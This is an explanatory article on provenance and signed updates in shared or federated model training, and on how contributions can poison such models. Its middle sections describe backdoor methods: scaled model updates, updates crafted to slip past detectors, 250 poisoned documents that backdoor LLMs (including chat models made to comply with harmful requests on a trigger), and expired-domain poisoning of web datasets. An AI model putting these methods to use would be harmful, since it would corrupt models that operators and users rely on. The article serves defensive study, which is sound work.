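# Signed updates and verifiable provenance as a defence against poisoned or unaccountable contributions to shared models

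## Shared training and the cryptographic tools used to account for it

In shared training, several parties build one machine-learning model, each supplying data, computing power or both. Hospitals and banks use it because confidentiality rules stop them from sharing records with each other, and volunteers use it because none of them owns enough hardware to train a large language model alone. A contributor is a party that supplies training data or changes to the model. The coordinator is the party or protocol that collects the changes, combines them and issues the next version of the model.

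A finished model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with no record of which contributor changed which number. If a contributor corrupts the model on purpose (poisoning) or runs broken code, the damage can't be traced to them from the model alone. Tracing it requires provenance, a record of where each piece of training data and each change to the model came from. Cryptography is useful here because the people who most need such a record often have no reason to trust whoever keeps it.

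### Who trains together

Researchers at Google coined the term federated learning for training on mobile phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) left each user's data on the phone, which sent back only a change to the shared model. Their design was nearly the opposite of an accountable one because it was meant to protect privacy. They saw no need to store updates after use, and an update that nobody keeps cannot leak private text later. They also pointed out that averaging works without knowing where an update came from, so phones could send theirs through Tor, an anonymising network. The paper mentions corrupted updates only as one of the practical issues it leaves out of scope.

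The term "federated learning" soon covered organisations as well. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguished "cross-device" training, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" training, typically with 2 to 100 organisations or data centres. The difference matters a great deal for provenance because a phone will probably take part only once and the server has no lasting name for it, while an organisation has an identity, can join every round and can remember what it did in the last one.

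Such groups currently rely mostly on legal contracts to hold them together. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of these projects, all of whom described collaborations under contract. The contracts cover the training protocol, the data each side should bring and the penalties for violation, and in every deployment one trusted party coordinated the work. Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives the other parties a legal means of retaliating against an attack but adds no defence against it. Legal retaliation is of little use without evidence of who sent what.

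Strangers who train a model together over the internet do not even have a contract. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early volunteer run in which the organisers admitted machines from an approved list and then assumed that every machine computed its gradients correctly. More recent runs have dropped the list. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter language model trained by at least 70 participants, who joined and left as they liked. The count is a lower bound because it tracks blockchain account numbers, which can change owners. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributor machines trained over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

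An "open" run can still have someone in charge. In the Covenant run, a validator scored the submissions and chose which ones entered the model. In the Agora run, a gatekeeper service admitted machines, and only the operator's own machines did the averaging. Other designs have no coordinator, and each contributor averages its model with those of a few neighbours. As Avent and colleagues observe, the model has no single global state during such a run, so a record-keeper has nothing obvious to refer to.

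In the third arrangement, pooled data sets, contributors hand over the examples themselves and the coordinator does all the training. The contributions to account for are then data rather than updates, and outsiders may want to check the coordinator's computation. Contributors who do not want to show their data can encrypt it first and let servers compute on the encrypted version. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) call this outsourced learning in *SoK*, and their measurements show that it can run a thousand times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning with encrypted updates was about ten times faster than outsourced learning, but it leaks the intermediate updates.

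### One round of training

Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

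Here w stands for the parameters, ∇L(w) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Exchanging gradients after every step would overload a home internet connection, so most shared runs let contributors take many steps on their own between exchanges.

1. The coordinator sends out the current model wₜ, the base model of round t.
2. Contributor k takes a fixed number of local steps on its own data and arrives at a local model vₖ.
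3. It sends back its update, the difference Δₖ = vₖ − wₜ. After a single plain gradient step this is just −η times the gradient; after fifty it is the sum of fifty such moves, each from a slightly different place.
4. The coordinator combines the updates by some rule, the aggregation, and the result is the base model of the next round.

The standard rule is a weighted average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

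In this formula, nₖ is the number of examples that contributor k holds and n is the total over all contributors. A coordinator who cannot see the data must either trust the nₖ that each contributor reports or weight the contributions without it. Lidin and colleagues took the second approach, giving each of the R selected contributors the weight 1/R after scaling the submissions so that no unusually large one could dominate.

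Averaging models works only because they all start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. An update is therefore meaningless without its base model, so a record of the update needs to identify that model too.

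The coordinator described here sees every individual update, and updates can reveal the data behind them. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In the masked version that Capano and colleagues describe, each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the sum, so the coordinator learns only the total, but it also cannot inspect individual updates.

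### A run of twenty organisations

In an example small enough to calculate with but close to real runs, twenty organisations train a model of 1 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, over 500 rounds. In every round, each organisation takes 50 local steps and submits one update. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues capped their rounds at 20 contributors (the mean was 16.9) and had each take 30 local steps.

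| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | 1 billion × 2 bytes | 2 GB |
| Updates | 20 × 500 | 10,000 |
| All updates together | 10,000 × 2 GB | 20 TB |
| Local steps | 20 × 500 × 50 | 500,000 |

Keeping the 500 base models as well adds another terabyte. Compression could make all this much smaller. The Covenant run transmitted only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position. With that scheme, an update to a billion parameters would take about 27 MB. The example uses the full 2 GB because that is the simplest case and an auditor may well want the full update.

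Twenty terabytes is an ordinary amount of storage for twenty organisations. The 500,000 local steps are harder to account for, because each ran on a machine that only its owner could observe.

### Six tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same string, so anyone who recomputes the hash of a 2 GB update and gets the recorded value can be confident that they have the identical file. The hash does not show who made the file or whether its contents are good. It also cannot show that two updates are nearly alike, because flipping one bit of a file changes the whole string.

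A commitment lets a party fix a value now and reveal it later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) states that a commitment must be binding (nobody can open it to a different value) and hiding (it reveals nothing about the value before it is opened). A bare hash is binding but hides poorly, because an outsider can hash a guess and compare the results. Hashing the value together with a secret random number prevents this. An organisation that commits to its data set before training round 1 cannot swap the data unnoticed in round 300, though the commitment does not show that it ever trained on those data.

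A Merkle tree commits to a whole list with a single hash, the Merkle root. To compute it, one hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Proving that one update is among the 10,000 in the example requires the update's own hash and 14 others, which total 448 bytes, whereas the full list of hashes would take 320 kB. The proof shows that the update is in the list and at what position, but not that the list is complete.

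Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The usual standard of security, as Balan and colleagues state it, is that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new one. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the key belongs to the organisation named on it, that the key has not been stolen, or that the signed contribution was produced honestly.

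An append-only log is a record that its keeper can add to, but whose earlier entries nobody can change or remove without detection. Each new state of the log commits to all earlier entries, often through a Merkle root, so a reader who saved last week's root can check that this week's log only adds to last week's. The log does not show that its entries are true or that its keeper recorded everything that happened. Unless the design guards against it, a keeper can also show different logs to readers who never compare them.

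A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, and no prover can convince one of a false statement, though in practical systems this second guarantee holds only against provers with realistic computing power. For training, the statement would be that a given procedure, run on the committed data, produced the committed parameters. Because the proof establishes only this, it is equally valid if the committed data are poisoned.

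### Five questions about a contribution

Suppose one of the twenty organisations submits an update in round 212. Someone responsible for the model could ask five separate questions about the update.

1. Who sent it?
2. Did anyone alter it after it left the sender?
3. Is the record complete, or did updates enter the model, or drop out of it, without an entry?
4. Did the organisation compute the update as it declared, from the data it declared?
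5. Is the update harmless?

A signature settles only the first two questions, and it identifies the signer only by a key. A run can have problems even when all its signatures are valid. If the coordinator discards one organisation's update without telling anyone, the other 9,999 signatures still verify. An organisation can also sign an update after taking ten local steps and declaring fifty, or after taking all fifty on data to which an outsider has added bad examples.

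Completeness depends on the log and on contributors checking that their own entries are in it. To verify that an organisation computed what it declared, someone must repeat some of the work, or the organisation must either train on hardware that can attest to the code or supply a zero-knowledge proof. All three add significant overhead over 500,000 steps. Proofs exist for single stages of a model's life, but as of 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no work that had joined them into one verifiable chain from the raw data to the model's answers.

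Unlike the other properties, harmlessness can't be checked against a key or hash, because it concerns how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried yet. It can only be tested. The Covenant validator did this without requiring proof of computation. It applied a submitted update to the model, measured whether the loss went down on small batches of data, and ranked contributors by their results over time. This method can catch an update that makes the model worse on those batches, but it is much less effective against one that improves the model on ordinary text and changes its behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

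## How a contribution can poison a shared model

A contributor can poison a shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts the training examples and then follows the agreed training procedure. In update poisoning, which most researchers call model poisoning, it crafts the update directly and may send numbers that honest training would never have produced. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a recent survey, still divides attacks this way.

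The difference between poisoning data and poisoning updates matters to an auditor. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that a data poisoner can hand over its entire data set and prove that it carried out every expected computation. An update poisoner generally has no data set that would account for what it sent. A contributor can also submit poisoned updates in good faith, for example if an outsider gets bad examples into a hospital's records or edits web pages that an organisation later downloads.

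Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, and the drop need not be dramatic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy in an honest run but reaches 78 to 82% under attack. An operator who has never seen the 85% will probably assume the lower figure is the best the data allow.

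Other attackers want a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a pattern that the attacker adds to the input, or a feature that some inputs already have, such as green paint on a car, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Tests on ordinary inputs will usually miss both kinds of backdoor.

### Multiplying an update

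Averaging appears to protect a shared model, because each of twenty equally weighted contributors has only a twentieth of the influence. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that plain averaging gives no such protection. Suppose an attacker has trained a model x that does the normal job well and also contains a backdoor. If it submits the difference x − wₜ, the shared model moves only one twentieth of the way towards x. So it submits twenty times the difference:

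Δ = 20 (x − wₜ)

The average then gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/20) · 20 (x − wₜ) + (1/20) Σ Δₖ = x + (1/20) Σ Δₖ

where the sum runs over the nineteen honest contributors. Late in training their updates are small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel and the next base model is nearly x. The cancellation is imperfect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that honest updates did not cancel in its experiments, and it replaces the fixed multiplier with one chosen between 1 and the number of contributors.

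Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. One attacker acting in one round brought the backdoor to almost 100% accuracy without lowering accuracy on the main task, though the backdoor weakened in later rounds. Training on the same bad images without the multiplication did not plant the backdoor in one round.

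When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the participants achieved as much as data poisoning by 20% of them. For a word-prediction model with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 8 attackers to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. The size of the advantage is less certain for this model, because the paper gives the number needed for data poisoning as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

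The original form of the attack is less practical now, since an update twenty times too large is easy to notice. If the coordinator caps the size of every update, as the Covenant run did in effect, an attacker can't shift the model more than any other contributor can unless it poses as several contributors (a Sybil attack). *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that multiplying the update by 5 or 10 made a backdoor only slightly more successful and reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the single-round attack less realistic in practical systems than submitting backdoored updates over several rounds, but notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. One of the twenty organisations takes part in all 500 rounds, so it can renew a fading backdoor in any round.

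Careful attackers have also adapted to the filters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training objective for any feature that the coordinator's detector would flag as unusual. Later, *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) reported that well-crafted updates get past most defences based on medians or distances. Defences with mathematical guarantees exist, but they can reduce accuracy. *CRFL* (2021) certifies that a model's predictions withstand backdoors up to a stated size. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CRFL's accuracy was 64.1%, against 86.6% for plain averaging.

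Secure aggregation helps the attacker here because it hides both the oversized update and its sender. If individual updates are visible and signed, the oversized update is evidence against its signer.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to measure the poisoning of language models as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a very large data set is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data. They kept the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the model and its training data.

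They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, and also tried half and double the amount of data for the two smaller sizes. Three random starts for each of the 24 combinations made 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, no attack succeeded. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training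 data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had over twenty times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter one.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the twenty organisations' 1-billion-parameter model would need 20 billion tokens. If each organisation supplied an equal share, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.04% of one organisation's text. Assuming documents are of similar length, a reviewer who read 1,000 drawn at random from that share would miss every poisoned one about two times in three.

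The result applies most directly to pooled data sets, since Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place on one stream of data. It is less clear whether 250 poisoned documents held by one of twenty organisations would still have an effect after averaging. In the image and word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, averaging cancelled most of a data poisoner's contribution.

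The backdoor was also a simple one that produced gibberish, which is easy to measure during training but of limited use to an attacker. In smaller experiments, the team taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. For the Llama model, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

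Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether planting more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

### The dispute over data poisoning

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that an update poisoner can do anything a data poisoner can, because it can train on poisoned data. How much more it can do is disputed, and the answer affects which defences a coordinator should use. Checking that contributors trained on their declared data adds a lot of safety if an attacker confined to data poisoning is nearly harmless, but little if that attacker is just as dangerous as an update poisoner.

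Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that federated learning in production is hard to poison, and that it matters a great deal whether an attacker is confined to poisoning data. Update poisoning requires breaking into the device, so they assume that an attacker could do this on at most 0.01% of phones, against 0.1% for data poisoning. Under plain averaging, data poisoning at that rate reduced accuracy on a handwriting benchmark from 83.4% to 81.4%. Update poisoning reduced it to 73.4% with a tenth as many phones. For groups of up to 100 organisations, they report that data poisoning was completely ineffective even against plain averaging.

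These findings are less reassuring for the twenty organisations than they appear. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only general damage, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. The percentages for phones do not apply either, because one dishonest organisation in twenty is already 5% of contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues also dismiss update poisoning between organisations, mainly on the grounds that contracts bind the parties and professionals maintain their software. That argument is reasonable for break-ins by outsiders but weak when an organisation itself wants to cheat.

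Farhadkhani and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that under certain conditions data poisoning can match any attack on the gradients that settles to a steady value. The attacker picks a target for the shared model and calculates which local model it would need to hold for the shared model to settle there. It then invents inputs and labels them with that local model's answers. Given enough of these examples, honest training produces the same local model and so reproduces the attack.

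In one experiment on handwritten digits, ten honest contributors held 6,000 images each. A single attacker with 2,000 invented images made the shared model label each digit as the next one up. The invented images included pixel values that no real image could have, and an attack restricted to valid values needed significantly more data.

The proof covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. It requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck, and a personalised form of federated learning in which every contributor keeps its own model. For deep neural networks, Farhadkhani and colleagues apply it only to the last layer and keep the other layers fixed.

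In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) extended the case to whole neural networks by experiment. At each training step, they computed a harmful gradient and searched for images whose gradients came close to it. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data could reduce an image classifier to random guessing. They still found data poisoning less effective overall than gradient attacks, which is unsurprising because a small colour image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers to imitate a gradient with millions of entries. Unlike an ordinary data poisoner, their attacker knows the current parameters and makes new poison for every step.

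A more recent theoretical result bears on this advantage. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how well a model trained among dishonest contributors performs on data it has not seen. Earlier theory had found no difference between the two kinds of attacker in how well the model fits the honest training data. Boudou and colleagues measured how far the model's loss on any example can change when someone replaces one honest training example, a quantity that limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data. If f of n contributors are dishonest, data poisoning adds a term of order

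f / (n − f)

whereas the upper bound for arbitrary updates grows as

√( f / (n − f) )

With one dishonest organisation in twenty, these come to about 0.05 and 0.23, ignoring constant factors. The comparison is firm only when at least a third of the contributors, here seven, are dishonest. Below that, Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for arbitrary updates, so the true gap could be smaller. The results also assume convex losses, which language models don't have.

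Part of their proof depends on timing. A contributor that can send anything can watch the others and react, while a data poisoner has to fix its data set before training begins. This suggests that a commitment to the data before round 1 would block the attack described by Bouaziz and colleagues, which needs new poison at every step, as well as help with later investigations. To block the attack, someone would have to check that the training used the committed data.

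The evidence suggests that confining contributors to data they have fixed in advance limits general damage. It gives much less support for this as a defence against backdoors, because the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used were also fixed in advance. Update poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning, but that does not make it the more likely attack. *PoiCGAN* (2026) rates it as far less practical, although that paper presents its own data-poisoning attack.

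### Failures of accountability without poison

A contributor can cheat without wanting to harm the model by free-riding, which means taking the shared model without doing the training. An organisation that submitted only zeros would skip 25,000 local steps over the run, and the shared model would move about 5% less in each round. Zeros are easy to notice, so a cleverer free-rider would send back the last change in the shared model, wₜ − wₜ₋₁. Every contributor can calculate this change from two successive base models, and it looks plausible because it is an average of real updates.

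A contributor that can read another's update before the deadline can copy it and sign the copy with its own key, and the signature will be valid. The copied organisation's data then carry 10% of the weight in the average instead of 5%, while the copier has contributed nothing. Comparing hashes catches only exact copies, so it is safer to have every contributor commit to its update and its own name together before anyone reveals an update.

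Someone can also resubmit an old update in a round whose base model it does not fit. If the signature covers only the update, it stays valid indefinitely, so anyone who kept a copy can do this. A signed update record that names the round and the base model prevents such reuse, but a lazy contributor can still sign its own old update again for the new round.

An update may pass through other companies' networks and storage on its way to the coordinator. Changing it along the way invalidates the signature, and the coordinator will detect this if it checks the signature against the bytes as they arrived, before decompressing or converting them. Without a signature, the damage looks like the contributor's own work, and the contributor has no good way to prove otherwise.

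Research on poisoning mostly assumes that the coordinator is honest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that their attacker does not control the aggregation. This is a strong assumption when the organisations compete. A coordinator can leave out an update, change one after checking its signature, apply false weights or issue a base model that is not the average of the updates. If all the updates are available, any organisation can download the round's 40 GB, recompute the average and compare it with the next base model. Secure aggregation rules out this check. Omission is harder to prove than alteration because the coordinator can claim that the missing update never arrived. To prove that it arrived, a contributor needs a signed receipt.

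### The attacks and the five questions

In the table, "yes" means that a reliable answer to the question would expose the attack. Knowing who sent a poisoned update shows whom to hold responsible once a test or investigation has found the poison, but does not reveal the poison itself.

| Attack | Who sent it? | Altered after sending? | Record complete? | Computed as declared? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
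| Data poisoning, general damage | no | no | no | no | yes, if the loss of accuracy is measurable |
| Data poisoning, backdoor | no | no | no | no | only if a test includes the trigger |
| Scaled update | no | no | no | yes | yes, by its size |
| Small crafted update | no | no | no | yes | sometimes |
| Free-riding | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Copying another's update | no | no | exact copies only | yes | no |
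| Replaying an old update | if the signature covers the round | no | exact copies only | yes | sometimes |
| Alteration in transit | no | yes | no | yes, but the blame falls on the contributor | sometimes |
| Coordinator drops an update | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Coordinator changes an update | no | yes, if others can check | yes, if others recompute the average | no | sometimes |

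## Recording where training data came from

Before round 1, a contributor fixes its training data by listing every item, with its source and hash, in a data manifest and committing to the whole list with one Merkle root.

### Making and checking a manifest

Suppose one of the twenty organisations holds a million items, for example medical reports that each carry a diagnosis as a label. It would take these steps:

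1. List the sources, noting for each item where it came from, when the organisation obtained it and who labelled it.
2. Hash each file, then hash the result together with the item's number, source and label. This second hash is the item's leaf in the tree.
3. Hash the leaves in pairs, and repeat until only the root remains.
4. Sign the root together with the name, version and date of the data set.
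5. Publish the signed root before training starts, either in an append-only log or by sending it to the other nineteen organisations.
6. Immediately before loading the data, recompute the root from the files that training will read, check the signature, and stop if anything differs.

With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings together, the leaf of item i is

leafᵢ = H( numberᵢ ‖ sourceᵢ ‖ labelᵢ ‖ H(fileᵢ) )

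The fields need fixed lengths or separators. Otherwise, different combinations of number, source and label could produce the same string. If the labels are confidential, each leaf also needs a secret random number so that nobody can work out a diagnosis by guessing.

Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so a million items need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Proving that one item belongs to the data set takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, whereas the full list of leaves would take 32 MB. The verifier computes the item's leaf, combines it with the first hash, combines the result with the second, and so on, then compares the final value with the signed root.

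A tree of four items shows what happens when someone changes a label:

root = H( H(leaf₁ ‖ leaf₂) ‖ H(leaf₃ ‖ leaf₄) )

Changing the label of item 3 changes leaf₃, which changes the hash of the right-hand pair and therefore the root. The left-hand pair keeps its old hash. In the million-item tree, changing one label alters its leaf and the 20 hashes above it, including the root. The new root alone does not identify the changed item, but anyone who kept the old tree can find it in 20 steps by comparing the old and new trees from the top and following the branch that differs.

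The final check is more useful in some training arrangements than in others. With pooled data, the coordinator checks what the contributors sent and will notice any change made in transit or storage. In federated learning, each organisation trains on its own data and so checks only itself. This protects it from an outsider who gets into its files, but without a replay or cryptographic proof of the training, a dishonest organisation can publish the root of one dataset and train on another. An auditor with access to some of the data can at least choose item numbers after the root is public and request those items with their 640-byte proofs.

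### Trucks relabelled as cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes a manifest of this kind, built for about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, and tests how easily false labels could corrupt a classifier trained on them. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. The resulting model classified 95.7% of test-set trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

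The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the data set but covered about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks available for training, which makes the result less surprising. Dahme's more general argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. If a class makes up a share β of the data, getting every example of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss it if the model got every truck wrong.

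Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. For an attack on 2% of the data, it lists 192 flipped truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet the 48 false labels did not lower it. The clean model may already have been poor at recognising trucks. A model that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%.

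In another attack, Dahme added a small white square to the poisoned spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the classifier takes as input. The square was meant to act as a backdoor trigger, but the false labels alone caused the model to misclassify 94.87% of test trucks, with or without the square.

In the proposed defence, the output of each pipeline stage carries a signature that the next stage checks, and the trainer verifies the Merkle root before loading any data. The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Dahme worries that an attacker could save today's signed manifests and forge provenance records once a quantum computer can break the older signature schemes.

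According to Dahme, checking signed files can detect both attacks, but measuring overall accuracy can detect neither. The paper's only evidence for the pipeline is a demonstration in which the program receives a poisoned manifest, reports that the roots do not match and stops. Any correct hash check will do this when someone has changed a label after signing. The paper does not test labels that were false before signing, although its list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation vendor. Such a vendor could sign its own false labels, and every later check would pass. Measuring accuracy separately for each class, which Dahme also recommends, would be much more likely to expose the missing trucks.

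### Data sets made of web addresses

Many image data sets are too large to distribute as files, or copyright and privacy rules prevent it. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and change the images before a user downloads them. The paper estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million.

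Even a much smaller share can be enough. In a simulation on a local copy, 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the data set, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The attacker in this simulation could not alter captions. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten data sets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

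Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer publishes a SHA-256 hash of every image, computed when the image was listed. The downloader hashes what it receives and discards anything that does not match. This check also discards images that a website has only resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

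Maintainers have adopted hashes unevenly. The maintainers of six data sets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, published image hashes after the researchers warned them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Two older collections of face photographs already had hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. Three large data sets released after the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes when the paper was revised in 2024.

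An organisation that downloads web data for the shared run should keep its own copy and record a hash of that copy in its manifest. The manifest then identifies the exact data the organisation holds, even if the web pages later change. Only the maintainer's original hashes can show whether the pages had already changed before the download.

### What existing standards sign

Several standards already define signed records for parts of this process. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers photographs, video and other media. As Balan and colleagues describe it, a C2PA manifest contains statements about who made a file, when, how and from which source files, along with a hash that ties the manifest to the file. The maker signs the statements and the hash together. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, but cropping the photograph breaks the link to the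 camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but users then have to trust that software. A watermark or fingerprint can reconnect an altered file with its manifest, but it does not show that the file is unchanged.

Software developers use in-toto and SLSA to record how they built a program. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that in-toto lets a project's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order, and lets users check signed statements against that plan. SLSA provides a format for describing how a build produced a file, and guidance on protecting the build. Applied to training data, such records could show that an approved team ran the filtering step after the labelling step, but not that the labels were correct.

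For finished models, the Open Source Security Foundation has a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing. A separate signature file lists every file in the release with its hash, and one signature covers the list. The list can include data sets. The software package *model-signing 1.1.1* verifies a model by checking the signature, then hashing the model's files again and comparing the results with the signed values. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format.

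The use of signing for data is more recent. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the open-source project that supplies much of the signing infrastructure, still described data sets and the provenance of training as future extensions. A talk at SciPy (2025) showed how to record models and data sets in a single manifest. A signature on such a manifest shows only that the files are the ones the signer released, not that the model was trained on those data sets.

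Atlas, a prototype from Intel, is designed to connect a model to the data it was trained on. Its software hashes everything that enters or leaves a stage of the pipeline and runs the stage inside a protected area of the processor. A key generated there signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the code that ran. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through training to the prepared data. The records go into an append-only log.

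Spoczynski and colleagues report that this added less than 8% to training time, but their preliminary tests covered only the fine-tuning of two fairly small language models. The prototype's protection centres on the main processor, and they acknowledge that support for attesting graphics processors, which do most of the computation in large training runs, is still limited. They also list distributed training as future work, so Atlas does not yet cover a run like that of the twenty organisations.

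| Standard or system | What the signature covers | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Statements about a media file's origin and edits, with a hash of the file | That the content is true |
| in-toto | Who carried out each step, with which inputs and outputs | That an approved party did the step honestly |
| SLSA | How a build produced a file | That the inputs were sound |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hashes of all files in a release | How anyone produced the files |
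| Atlas | The inputs, outputs and code of every pipeline stage | That the data were clean when they entered the pipeline |

The most practical choice for the twenty organisations at present is probably one manifest each in the OpenSSF format, with an extra file listing the source of each item. C2PA records would help for any images that have them.

### Official guidance and law

The steps for making a manifest agree closely with official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how they changed. It also recommends signing the original data, having whoever makes a later revision sign that revision, and using signature schemes that resist quantum computers.

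For web data sets, the agencies recommend the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, in which maintainers publish hashes and downloaders discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also advise maintainers to download the listed items again from time to time and remove or review any that have changed. If the training database fails its certificate check at the start of a run, they recommend aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

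The guidance is less definite about data quality. The NSA and its partners ask organisations to verify "as much as possible" that data are free of malicious material before signing them, and describe filtering web-scale data as a best-effort task. Because raw web crawls have no trusted original version to hash, the agencies advise organisations that can't examine such data properly not to use them until some trusted infrastructure exists.

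An append-only record can conflict with the need to delete old material. A manifest of hashes makes this easier to manage, because an organisation can delete a patient's report together with the secret random number in its leaf and leave the old root in the log, where it reveals nothing about the report.

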